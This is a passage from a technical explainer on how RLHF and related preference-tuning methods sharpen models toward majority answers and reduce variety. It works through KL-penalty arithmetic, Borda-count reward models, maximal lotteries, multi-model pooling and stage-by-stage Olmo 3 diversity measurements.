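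At β = 0.1 with an even-handed starting model, the tenth power magnifies any lead in the pool. In the earlier example with preferences of (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) and (0.01, 0.60, 0.39), the compromise, C, rises from 72% in the logarithmic pool to more than 99.9999%. With preferences of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), C falls from 22% to 0.2%, while A and B remain tied and rise to almost 50% each.

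When the developer pools comparisons instead of adding up rewards, the power of 1/β applies after the averaging. With two responses, the fitted reward reflects the average share of people who prefer each one, as a linear pool would.

### From 80% to 99.9999%

Slocum and colleagues work through this two-response case. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores satisfy exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p). Putting this into the formula for the tuned policy gives

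$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so tuning raises the odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer A, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the starting model favours neither response, the tuned model produces A 99.9999% of the time.

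The table gives the tuned probability of A for this split and two closer ones, again from an even start.

| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | 99.9999998% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split in preferences. At β = 0.1, a narrow majority still leaves the minority a noticeable share, but at β = 0.01, even a two-point lead gives the majority nearly all of the probability.

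Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two responses with the Plackett–Luce model, a generalization of Bradley–Terry. The share of people who rank a response first replaces p. In the survey on income inequality, 55% chose A, 20% B, 15% C and 10% D. If the model starts with equal probabilities for all four responses and β = 0.1, tuning raises the probability of A to 99.996%. This assumes that people who chose C or D would split between A and B in the same 55 to 20 ratio as everyone else.

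This calculation doesn't pull the answer towards the middle. If we swap A's and D's survey figures, it produces a model that recommends lower taxes on the wealthy 99.996% of the time. The answers become nearly identical, but they are as partisan as the majority. A compromise wins only if it already has the highest score. With several options, that depends on how the reward model turns comparisons into scores. It does this much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others voters rank below it.

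The magnification doesn't require a diverse group either. One annotator who chose A in 80% of repeated comparisons would produce the same policy. Disagreement reduces the effect, because it narrows the gap between the scores. Suppose two groups of equal size prefer opposite answers, each by 99 to 1. Tuning on either group alone at β = 0.1 gives odds of 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰ to one. Pooling their comparisons gives a 50/50 split and a gap of zero, so the starting model's odds don't change. In this case, combining opposed preferences preserves variety that tuning on either group alone would have removed.

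All these figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may not come close to. The policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and values of β from different projects aren't comparable unless the rewards have the same scale.

### The penalty or the starting model?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety because a developer who raises its weight, β, to get more variety also ties the model more closely to its starting point. Weakening the penalty, however, makes the loss worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no penalty at all, a 51/49 split is enough for the best policy to give only the majority's answer.

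*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse because every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can still fall as low as 0.0001%, so the model would almost never give that response.

Xiao and colleagues object mainly to the influence of the starting model. They set β to 1 and assume a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Even then, the policy matches those preferences only if the starting model gives the responses equal probability. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but the starting model gives it only 10%. Tuning multiplies A's starting odds of 1/9 by 4, so A ends up with 31%. If the starting model gives A 1%, it ends up with 4%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model practically disregards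 minority preferences, though in this example the majority is underrepresented.

To see how lopsided starting models are, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. With Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response very often had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of this. The comparison is also between exact wordings, so a starting model could give one text a much higher probability than another and still divide its probability evenly between the positions the two texts express.

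Their training runs suggest that the optimum can be a poor guide to what happens in practice. With standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, entropy fell only from 1.05 to 0.92 when β went from 1 to 0.1. On OPT-1.3B, entropy was 1.84 at β = 1 and 1.85 at β = 0.1.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula and argue that successful training can itself make a model lose variety, because the policy it aims for is already concentrated. If the starting model gives two responses the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes one of them more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the two rewards are equal, the responses keep their starting odds at every β, so a rare answer that is just as good as a common one stays rarer.

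The disagreement matters most when deciding what to change. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which the usual penalty measures KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of the rewards and starting probabilities. For contested questions, though, the direction can make a large difference. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, their formula for the reversed penalty gives B 3.5%, compared with 0.0001% under the usual one. That is still far below 20%, and reversing the penalty doesn't help when two responses have equal rewards.

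Their simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. But under the formula, the odds of 1 against 2 should not have changed. Either the base model already favoured 1 very strongly, or something in the training process added to the imbalance.

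Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could magnify a majority. When training follows the reward alone, the push towards an answer equals its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. As long as some worse answers remain, the more common of two equally good answers gets the larger push, which makes it more common still. They argue that the KL penalty only resists this feedback, and propose dividing each reward by how often the answer occurs. In a toy problem with four equally rewarded regions, the usual algorithm put most of its probability on one, while the corrected version covered all four.

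GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty but change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives a bonus to good responses that the starting model rarely produces. The bonus is just large enough to make every response above a quality threshold equally likely. They tested MARA on Qwen3-1.7B with open-ended chat prompts. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. MARA also scored higher on a separate reward model, but it didn't improve variety in meaning as measured by embeddings.

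The standard methods lost very little in this test. The drop from 4.01 to 3.88 is about half the reported standard error, and far smaller than the collapse in the formula's worst cases. MARA also isn't meant to represent a population. On a contested question, it would give a view held by 20% of people the same probability as one held by 80%, if both cleared the threshold.

### Reward models and split judgements

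The reward model may not record the split among annotators as accurately as assumed so far. A common practice is to reduce several annotators' judgements to the majority's choice before fitting, so a three-to-one vote enters the data just as a unanimous vote would.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined individual annotators' judgements in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

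They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One type predicted each response's score on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. When trained on combined labels, it scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart if annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 if they disagreed, and 1.34 if some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The average gap was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. So this model distinguished disagreement from agreement only weakly, and its scores were further apart for strong disagreements than for disagreements in general.

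Training on every annotator's judgement made the models less decisive overall. For pairs in MultiPref that most annotators called a tie, the Bradley–Terry model's average preference for the response it scored higher fell from 66% to 58%. That average is bound to be somewhat above 50%, because it always uses the higher-scored response. But if two responses start out equally likely, tuning at β = 0.1 turns a 58% preference into a 96 to 4 split, even when most annotators called the pair a tie.

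### Separating variety from the starting model

If the trouble is that β does two jobs, the obvious remedy is to use two numbers. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy bonus in the KL penalty a weight of α and leaves β as the weight on cross-entropy, the pull towards the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

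Setting α equal to β is the same as using the ordinary method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 80/20 preference keeps its exponent of one, but the starting model's probabilities have an exponent of only 0.1, which reduces their influence. If the starting model gives A only 10%, the tuned model gives it 76%, compared with 31% under ordinary tuning with β = 1.

However, the starting model's probabilities also keep the text readable. Suppose a garbled response is 10³⁰ times less likely than a fluent one under the starting model. Raising that ratio to the power 0.1 reduces it to 1,000, which may not be enough to offset the vastly greater number of garbled strings. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem with their remedy, which amounts to α = 1 and β = 0. On OPT-1.3B, it produced text with a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally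 likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. On Llama-2-7B, the perplexities were 7.15 and 5.48.

The revised version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It brought the models' preferences between pairs of responses closer to the reward model's, cutting the measured mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. But a closer match evidently doesn't guarantee more varied text, since the outputs generally had lower entropy than those of standard RLHF. The Llama model with the 29% improvement had an entropy of 0.79, compared with 1.05 for standard RLHF, and its responses were more than twice as long.

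In practice, SPL also falls well short of full proportionality. Its optimal policy is the ordinary tuned policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so Slocum and colleagues call α/β a "global temperature". Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities one token at a time, and each unlikely token can spoil the rest of the sentence. Global temperature flattens the probabilities of whole responses without changing their order.

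They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and drew 16 responses for each of 500 prompts. SPL offered better trade-offs than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it beat every alternative sampling method in six. Quality fell as variety rose, but the output was mostly intelligible even at high global temperatures.

The downside is easier to see on mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that a different Mistral model solved in a single attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts.

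| GSM8K problems | DPO, 1 attempt | SPL, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | SPL, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

These figures are for a global temperature of 1.1. Variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, where repeating the most likely approach wastes most of the attempts. Ordinary temperature scaling achieved part of the gain, scoring 54.1% on the hard problems. When the researchers added a filter that removes very unlikely tokens, DPO did better than SPL on the hard GSM8K problems, while SPL still did better on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set.

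The opinion test used 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 Political Compass statements, and GPT-4o-mini graded how far each response agreed. At a global temperature of 2, SPL's positions varied more than DPO's. Ordinary temperature produced a similar spread but much more garbled text. The test measured only spread, not whether the mix of positions resembled any population's. In theory, the mix would still be far from proportional. In the 80/20 example, a global temperature of 2 reduces the exponent from 10 to 5, which leaves the majority's answer at 99.9%. Matching the split would take a global temperature of 10.

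### When disagreement is noise

Proportional representation isn't always desirable. If A is a correct proof and 20% of annotators miss this, a model that gives the wrong proof 20% of the time is reproducing their mistakes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the tuned policy as a kind of Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the tilt as the evidence. On this interpretation, β = 0.1 weights the evidence ten times as heavily as β = 1, which is reasonable if the votes are many independent judgments of the same fact.

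Slocum and colleagues accept part of this argument. In the dataset they used for their chat experiments, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. The researchers suggest this is one reason performance drops at high α, since sharpening corrects such errors much as a majority vote would.

Zhang and colleagues' samples of disagreements suggest that error explains only a minority of them. Annotators differed over how long a response should be in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset. Errors in the responses, which annotators might miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. A case could have several causes. However, the study had excluded pairs with only slight preferences, where we'd expect the most random choices.

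Sharpening can also turn noise into a preference. Slocum and colleagues mention a choice between two synonyms, where nobody minds which one the model uses. If 100 annotators choose at random, a 55/45 split can easily occur by chance, and tuning at β = 0.1 would make the model use the more frequently chosen word 88% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar comparisons may average out some of this noise, but it would not average out a slight, meaningless habit that many annotators share.

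A developer needs a way to tell divided judgements from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These did this better than single-score models, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use these predictions to sharpen the agreed judgements and leave the divided ones closer to their original split, which a single β for every prompt can't do.

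## Which answer wins when people disagree

Preference tuning makes the highest-scoring answer more likely, and the usual scoring method works like a Borda count. Other training methods amount to other voting rules. One rule may pick the majority's favourite while another picks a compromise from the same preferences.

### Borda count in the reward model

In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With three options, a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. An option's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters' rankings.

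Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. They assume unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

The core of the proof is the condition for the best fit. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, r(a) the fitted score, and σ the logistic function, which converts a gap between scores into a predicted chance of winning. At the best fit, every response a satisfies

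$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

In other words, the model correctly predicts each response's total number of wins. The sums can include a's comparison with itself, which adds one half to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The researchers add a penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists, and this doesn't change the order.

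The assumption about pairs matters in practice because developers often collect comparisons between a model's own responses. If they draw both responses independently from that model, the same argument applies, with each b weighted by how often the model generates it. The reward model then ranks responses by their chance of beating a response drawn from the model. The winner therefore depends on which other responses annotators saw, as well as on what they think of the leading ones.

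Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on an artificial set of responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, a response is worth twice its number in half the judgements and zero in the other half. The average value therefore keeps rising with the number, but the Borda count, given here as the share of comparisons won, peaks at 0.90 for responses just below 0.8 and never exceeds 0.55 for contested ones. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, so optimizing them would lead to the best uncontroversial response instead of a contested one with a higher average value.

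### When a second choice wins

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Three of the five prefer blue to red, but red wins because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last.

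Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences puts red about 0.31 above blue, which predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time. Red actually wins 40% of the time. No three scores can match all the comparisons, so the fit matches each answer's total wins but gets this pair wrong. If the starting model gives all three answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the tuned model would answer red about 95% of the time. If nobody had compared green with the other two, it would answer blue 98% of the time. Green would almost never appear in either case.

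The researchers reproduced this reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons. Standard RLHF gave nearly all the probability to red when there were three colours and to blue when there were two.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a case in which the compromise loses. Their "voters" are three queries, and the options are three strategies for answering them. The model can't tell the queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all three. The arithmetic would be the same for three people, two of whom rank the options A, C, B and one of whom ranks them B, C, A. A gets 4 points, C, the compromise, gets 3, and B gets 2.

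C is everyone's second choice, but it may have the highest total value. If A is worth 1, 1 and 0 to the three voters and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, then C's total is 2.3 and A's is 2, but A still wins the Borda count.

These results differ because of how many places apart each voter puts the two leading options. Three people put blue one place above red, which gives blue 3 points over red. Two people put red two places above blue, with green in between, which gives red 4 points over blue, so red wins. In the other example, two voters put A one place above C and only one voter puts C one place above A, so A wins. A compromise can therefore beat a majority's favourite if the minority ranks that favourite far enough below the compromise.

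With only three options and two camps whose rankings are exact opposites, the middle option, C, can't win outright. It always averages one point per voter, and the larger camp's favourite, A, averages more. But if the comparisons also include two weaker versions of C, which all three voters rank immediately below it, C gets 9 points and A gets 8. Adding two weaker versions of A instead gives A 10 points and C 5. Since a single position can be worded in many ways, the mix of responses in the training data could easily decide whether a compromise wins.

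Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values response c at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a also beats each of the others in a majority vote. But b has the highest Borda count, at 0.60 against 0.57 for a. If a model started out equally likely to give each response, tuning it at β = 0.1 would make it produce b about 81% of the time. This is close to the usual complaint about blandness, because a mildly acceptable answer displaces one that most people love.

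A response's Borda count is equivalent to its average percentile in people's rankings. Improving a response from good to superb may hardly change its percentile, so strong feelings often count for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training removes the information, a small gain for the majority and a large loss for the students who need the grant. The researchers add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

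No method that uses only comparisons can always find the response with the highest average value. Suppose half of people value response b 3 units more than response a, and the other half value it 1 unit less. Then b has the higher average value. If the first half value b only 1 unit more and the other half value it 3 units less, a has the higher average. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so they can't show which response has the higher average.

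### Lotteries over answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. If you draw one answer from the maximal lottery and another from any other distribution, a randomly chosen person will prefer the lottery's answer at least half the time, counting ties as half. Such a lottery always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player proposes an answer and tries to win the comparison.

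An option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green. The lottery randomizes when majorities form a cycle. For example, one person might rank the colours red, blue, green, another green, red, blue, and a third blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

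Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model towards this kind of lottery. It evaluates a response by how often people prefer it to the responses of a competing policy, typically the model itself, and doesn't require each response to have a fixed score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this type on Gemma 2 2B. The trained model answered blue in the five-person example. In the cycle, it gave each colour a probability of about 33%, whereas standard RLHF gave all the probability to one colour, green in that run. The three colours have equal Borda counts in the cycle, so an accidental difference in their scores must have determined which one won.

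The maximal lottery preserves variety when preferences form a cycle, but not when one answer has an ordinary majority. In the imagined survey on income inequality, 55% of people put the minimum wage first, so the lottery selects it every time. It would do the same with a 51% majority, because it isn't designed to reproduce the population's split. These experiments used artificial preferences, so they can't show how often real ones form cycles.

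The lottery can also choose a compromise. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, C, B, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank C first. C beats both A and B by 60% to 40%, so the lottery always chooses it. The Borda count also chooses C. C wins because neither camp has a majority and each prefers C to the other camp's favourite.

In practice, Nash learning can keep a KL penalty, which leaves some variety. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and a share p of people prefer A, Vojnović's formula puts the odds of A at exp((p − ½)/β). At β = 0.1, a response preferred by 55% of people gets 62% of the probability, and one preferred by 80% gets 95%. Ordinary preference tuning at the same β would give them 88% and 99.9999%. Nash learning is less extreme because it uses win rates, which can't exceed 100%, while ordinary tuning uses the gap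 between Bradley–Terry scores, which has no limit. But a developer can use a smaller β, and at β = 0.01 the response preferred by 55% gets 99.3% under Nash learning too.

### Models that pool one another's policies

The methods described so far combine people's preferences before or while training one model. Vojnović studies several models that each have their own preference data and keep adjusting to one another. In every round, each model starts from a reference policy and shifts probability towards the responses that do well on its own data. The reference can be the model's original policy or a logarithmic pool of the current policies of the models it observes. A model's influence is its long-run share of attention in the network.

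Performance can be measured with fixed rewards, whose sizes matter, or by how often a response beats the other models' current responses. The second method uses only comparisons, so even the strongest preference counts for no more than a guaranteed win.

Vojnović's example has three models with equal values of β and even starting policies. Its rewards are as follows:

| | Influence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
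| Central model | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each of the other two | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average reward | | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

With pooled references and fixed rewards, all three models end up answering A, which has the highest weighted average. When only comparisons count, they end up answering B. The central model's data favour A over B almost 100% of the time, which is 50 percentage points above an even split. Multiplying that by the model's influence of a quarter gives 0.125. The other two models' data favour B 73% of the time, only 23 points above an even split, but multiplying that by their combined influence of three quarters gives a larger number, about 0.17.

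C is every model's second choice, but it wins under neither rule. It has the lowest average reward and would lose a weighted comparison with either A or B, because the central model's reward for C is only 0.3, compared with 6 for A. If that reward were 5, C would have the highest average, at 1.625, and would beat both A and B in weighted comparisons. Repeatedly pooling policies favours the compromise only if it is good enough for the people or models on each side.

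Pooling doesn't protect variety either, because every round adds a new push towards high rewards. With fixed rewards and β = 1, the pool of all the models' policies, weighted by influence, after t rounds is

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,\bar r(y)}$$

where r̄ is the weighted average reward. This is the formula for a single tuned policy with β replaced by 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore as sharp as tuning once at β = 0.1, and the sharpening continues for as long as the rounds do.

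A fixed reference stops the collapse. If each model keeps returning to its own original policy, every response retains some probability, and the models' policies generally stay different. In another version of the example, the central model never updates, and the other two learn from it and end up answering A 71% of the time and B 26%. Their answers remain varied, but most are A, which both models' own rewards rank last.

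Vojnović also ran the fixed-reward version with three copies of a small language model, each tuned towards a different attribute rated by HelpSteer2's annotators. One copy had the largest weight, either because it optimized harder or because it had more influence on the others. He analysed the 220 to 234 prompts, out of 400, on which these weights changed the predicted winner. At first, the pooled policy favoured the predicted response on fewer than half of these prompts. After 25 rounds, it did so on 94% of them in one set-up and 93% in the other.

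This is good evidence that the weights determine the winner even when training only approximates the formula. It is weak evidence about blandness, because the experiment tracked only the relative probabilities of two existing responses. There was no third response that could have been a compromise, and the models didn't write new answers whose variety could be compared.

### Retraining on selected answers

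Developers also select the better samples of text that earlier models wrote and train new models on them. If they select by a single standard, repeating the process tends to narrow the model's output. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the selectors have different tastes.

In their set-up, the model generates a batch of candidates, and one of two reward functions, r₁ or r₂, is chosen at random to pick a winner. The first has probability q. Higher-scoring candidates are more likely to win, and the model then trains on the winners. With large batches, each round changes the policy as follows, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂):

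$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}\right]$$

This is a linear pool of two policies, each tilted towards one taste. Tuning on the sum of the rewards would multiply the tilts instead, which can change which answer wins. Suppose the two tastes are equally common, and each gives its own favourite answer 4 units more reward than the other's favourite and 1 unit more than a compromise. The compromise has the highest total reward, so repeatedly tuning on the sum would lead to it. But if the two favourites already share nearly all the probability, selection by alternating tastes cuts the compromise's probability by about 28% in each round.

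When two strongly opposed tastes are equally common, a rare compromise response becomes more common only if people on each side would choose it over their own favourite in more than about a third of comparisons. Below that rate it dies out, even if it is everyone's second choice.

Falahati and colleagues prove that if the tastes are far enough apart, the model keeps both kinds of favourite, in proportions close to q and 1 − q. For example, if q is one half and each taste scores its own favoured region at least 3 units above the other's, each region's long-run share is between 47% and 53%. The theorem assumes that everything outside the two regions loses probability in every round. This assumption rules out a successful compromise from the start, as the researchers acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't show that different tastes always preserve variety.

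The first experiments varied the distance between the points that two reward functions, representing different tastes, favour on a plane. When the points were far apart, the model kept two separate clusters with little between them. It collapsed to a narrow compromise between the points once the distance fell below about 2 in the experiment's units.

Minority preferences did less well in an experiment with images. The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of picture, using two rewards that favoured different classes. When the two rewards were used equally often, the entropy of the classes in the output was 1.58 bits. When one was used 70% of the time, the entropy fell to 0.05 bits, about the same as with a single reward and well below the 0.88 bits of a 70/30 mixture of two classes. Using both rewards did not guarantee each a proportional share of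 the output, perhaps because they were not separated enough for the theorem to apply.

The researchers also retrained GPT-2 with two target response lengths. The entropy of the lengths stayed higher when the targets were further apart, so the model didn't settle on one intermediate length. But you can't tell from entropy alone whether the model produced a mixture of short and long responses or a broad spread of medium ones.

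### Offering several answers

A developer can avoid choosing a single winner by showing the user several answers. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that gives k answers and lets the user pick the best. They prove that some policy, sampled independently k times, achieves the following guarantee against any single rival answer: with probability at least k/(k + 1), a random user will like their pick at least as much as the rival. That probability is two thirds for two answers and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee a higher rate for every possible population.

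The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom proposes one answer and tries to beat everyone else's. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, so by symmetry each wins at most one time in k + 1. No player can gain by switching to another policy, so no rival answer can win more often than that against k samples from the equilibrium policy.

Drawing k samples from a model trained by Nash learning doesn't give the same guarantee. If 55% of people always choose A over B and the other 45% always choose B, that model answers A every time. Against a rival that offers B, it wins 55% of comparisons whether it gives one copy of A or a hundred. Cai and Zheng show that for some populations, extra samples leave the guaranteed win rate barely above one half.

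Their own equilibrium policy is more varied. If identical answers split a user's vote equally, the policy in this example gives A 65% of the time and B 35% for k = 2. For k = 3, A's share is 59%, and as k increases it approaches 55%, the population's actual split. Preference tuning at a small β moves the policy away from that split towards the majority, and optimizing for a choice among many answers moves it back.

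When a policy offers few answers, small minorities can still lose out. If it offers k answers, the guarantee requires it to include an answer only if that answer is the favourite of more than one person in k + 1. In the survey on income inequality, 10% of people chose lower taxes on the wealthy. The guarantee would require a policy to include this answer only if the policy offered at least ten answers.

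Cai and Zheng's result is theoretical. When a policy gives more than one answer, they have no general guarantee that ordinary self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will find the equilibrium. The benefit also depends on users seeing all the answers. If a policy designed for k answers supplies only one, its guaranteed win rate falls to 1/(k + 1), or one third when k is two.

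## How much variety training removes, and what causes it

The formulas for preference tuning allow anything from a slight tilt toward high-reward responses to near-certainty of producing them, depending on β and the size of the rewards. Only measurements can show how much variety models lose in practice. The most detailed measurements here come from Karouzos and colleagues, who sampled Olmo 3 models at every stage of three training routes that start from the same base model.

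### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Think models learn to reason at length before answering. They go through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models answer directly. They start from the fine-tuned Think model and get a second round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, including several GPT models, before their own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

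The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, school mathematics, programming, story writing and contested questions. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning between responses to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's average.

| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
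|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for fine-tuning covers both rounds. The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score, which has a maximum of 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so in ordinary use its output would probably be more varied and the loss would look larger.

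On story prompts, training reduced variety in meaning but not in wording. The measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Checking only for repeated phrases would therefore make the trained model's stories seem more varied. The stories also got better, with another model preferring Think's and Instruct's to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept practically all of the base model's variety on this task, but their stories were preferred only about half the time.

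The drop was larger on prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models that includes contested topics. Think and Instruct both lost 78% of the base model's distance in meaning, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Most of this happened during fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. Fine-tuning accounts for 75 of the 78 points for Think and 65 for Instruct. DPO, which trains on preference comparisons, accounts for about 3 points for Think and 11 for Instruct.

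Responses can be close in meaning by this measure and still take opposite positions, so the contradiction classifier is a useful check. Its score is above 1 when pairs of responses contradict each other more than they support each other. On PRISM, it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think may therefore still have given conflicting answers, although Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these reflect a range of views or inconsistency. The classifier is also rough for long answers, because it compares each sentence in one response only with the sentence in the same position in the other.

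### Fewer mistakes, or fewer good answers?

Training is meant to remove some variety. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model is right in 56% of single attempts and Think in 93%, so some of the variety Think lost was wrong answers.

The share of the loss that remained after the researchers corrected for this, by comparing only correct responses, differed a great deal between tasks:

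- IFEval (instructions with checkable rules about format): 83%
- Mathematics problems: 57–64%
- MBPP (short programming tasks): 38%
- HumanEval (another programming set): less than 10%

Nearly all of the measured loss of variety on HumanEval came from wrong programs disappearing, while most of the loss on IFEval was a real narrowing among acceptable responses. The correction requires a way to check which responses are correct, so nobody can apply it to stories or to the contested questions in PRISM, where blandness matters most.

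When a model's correct answers become less varied, it gains less from voting, a common way to use extra computing power by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but a fairer comparison showed the same pattern. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

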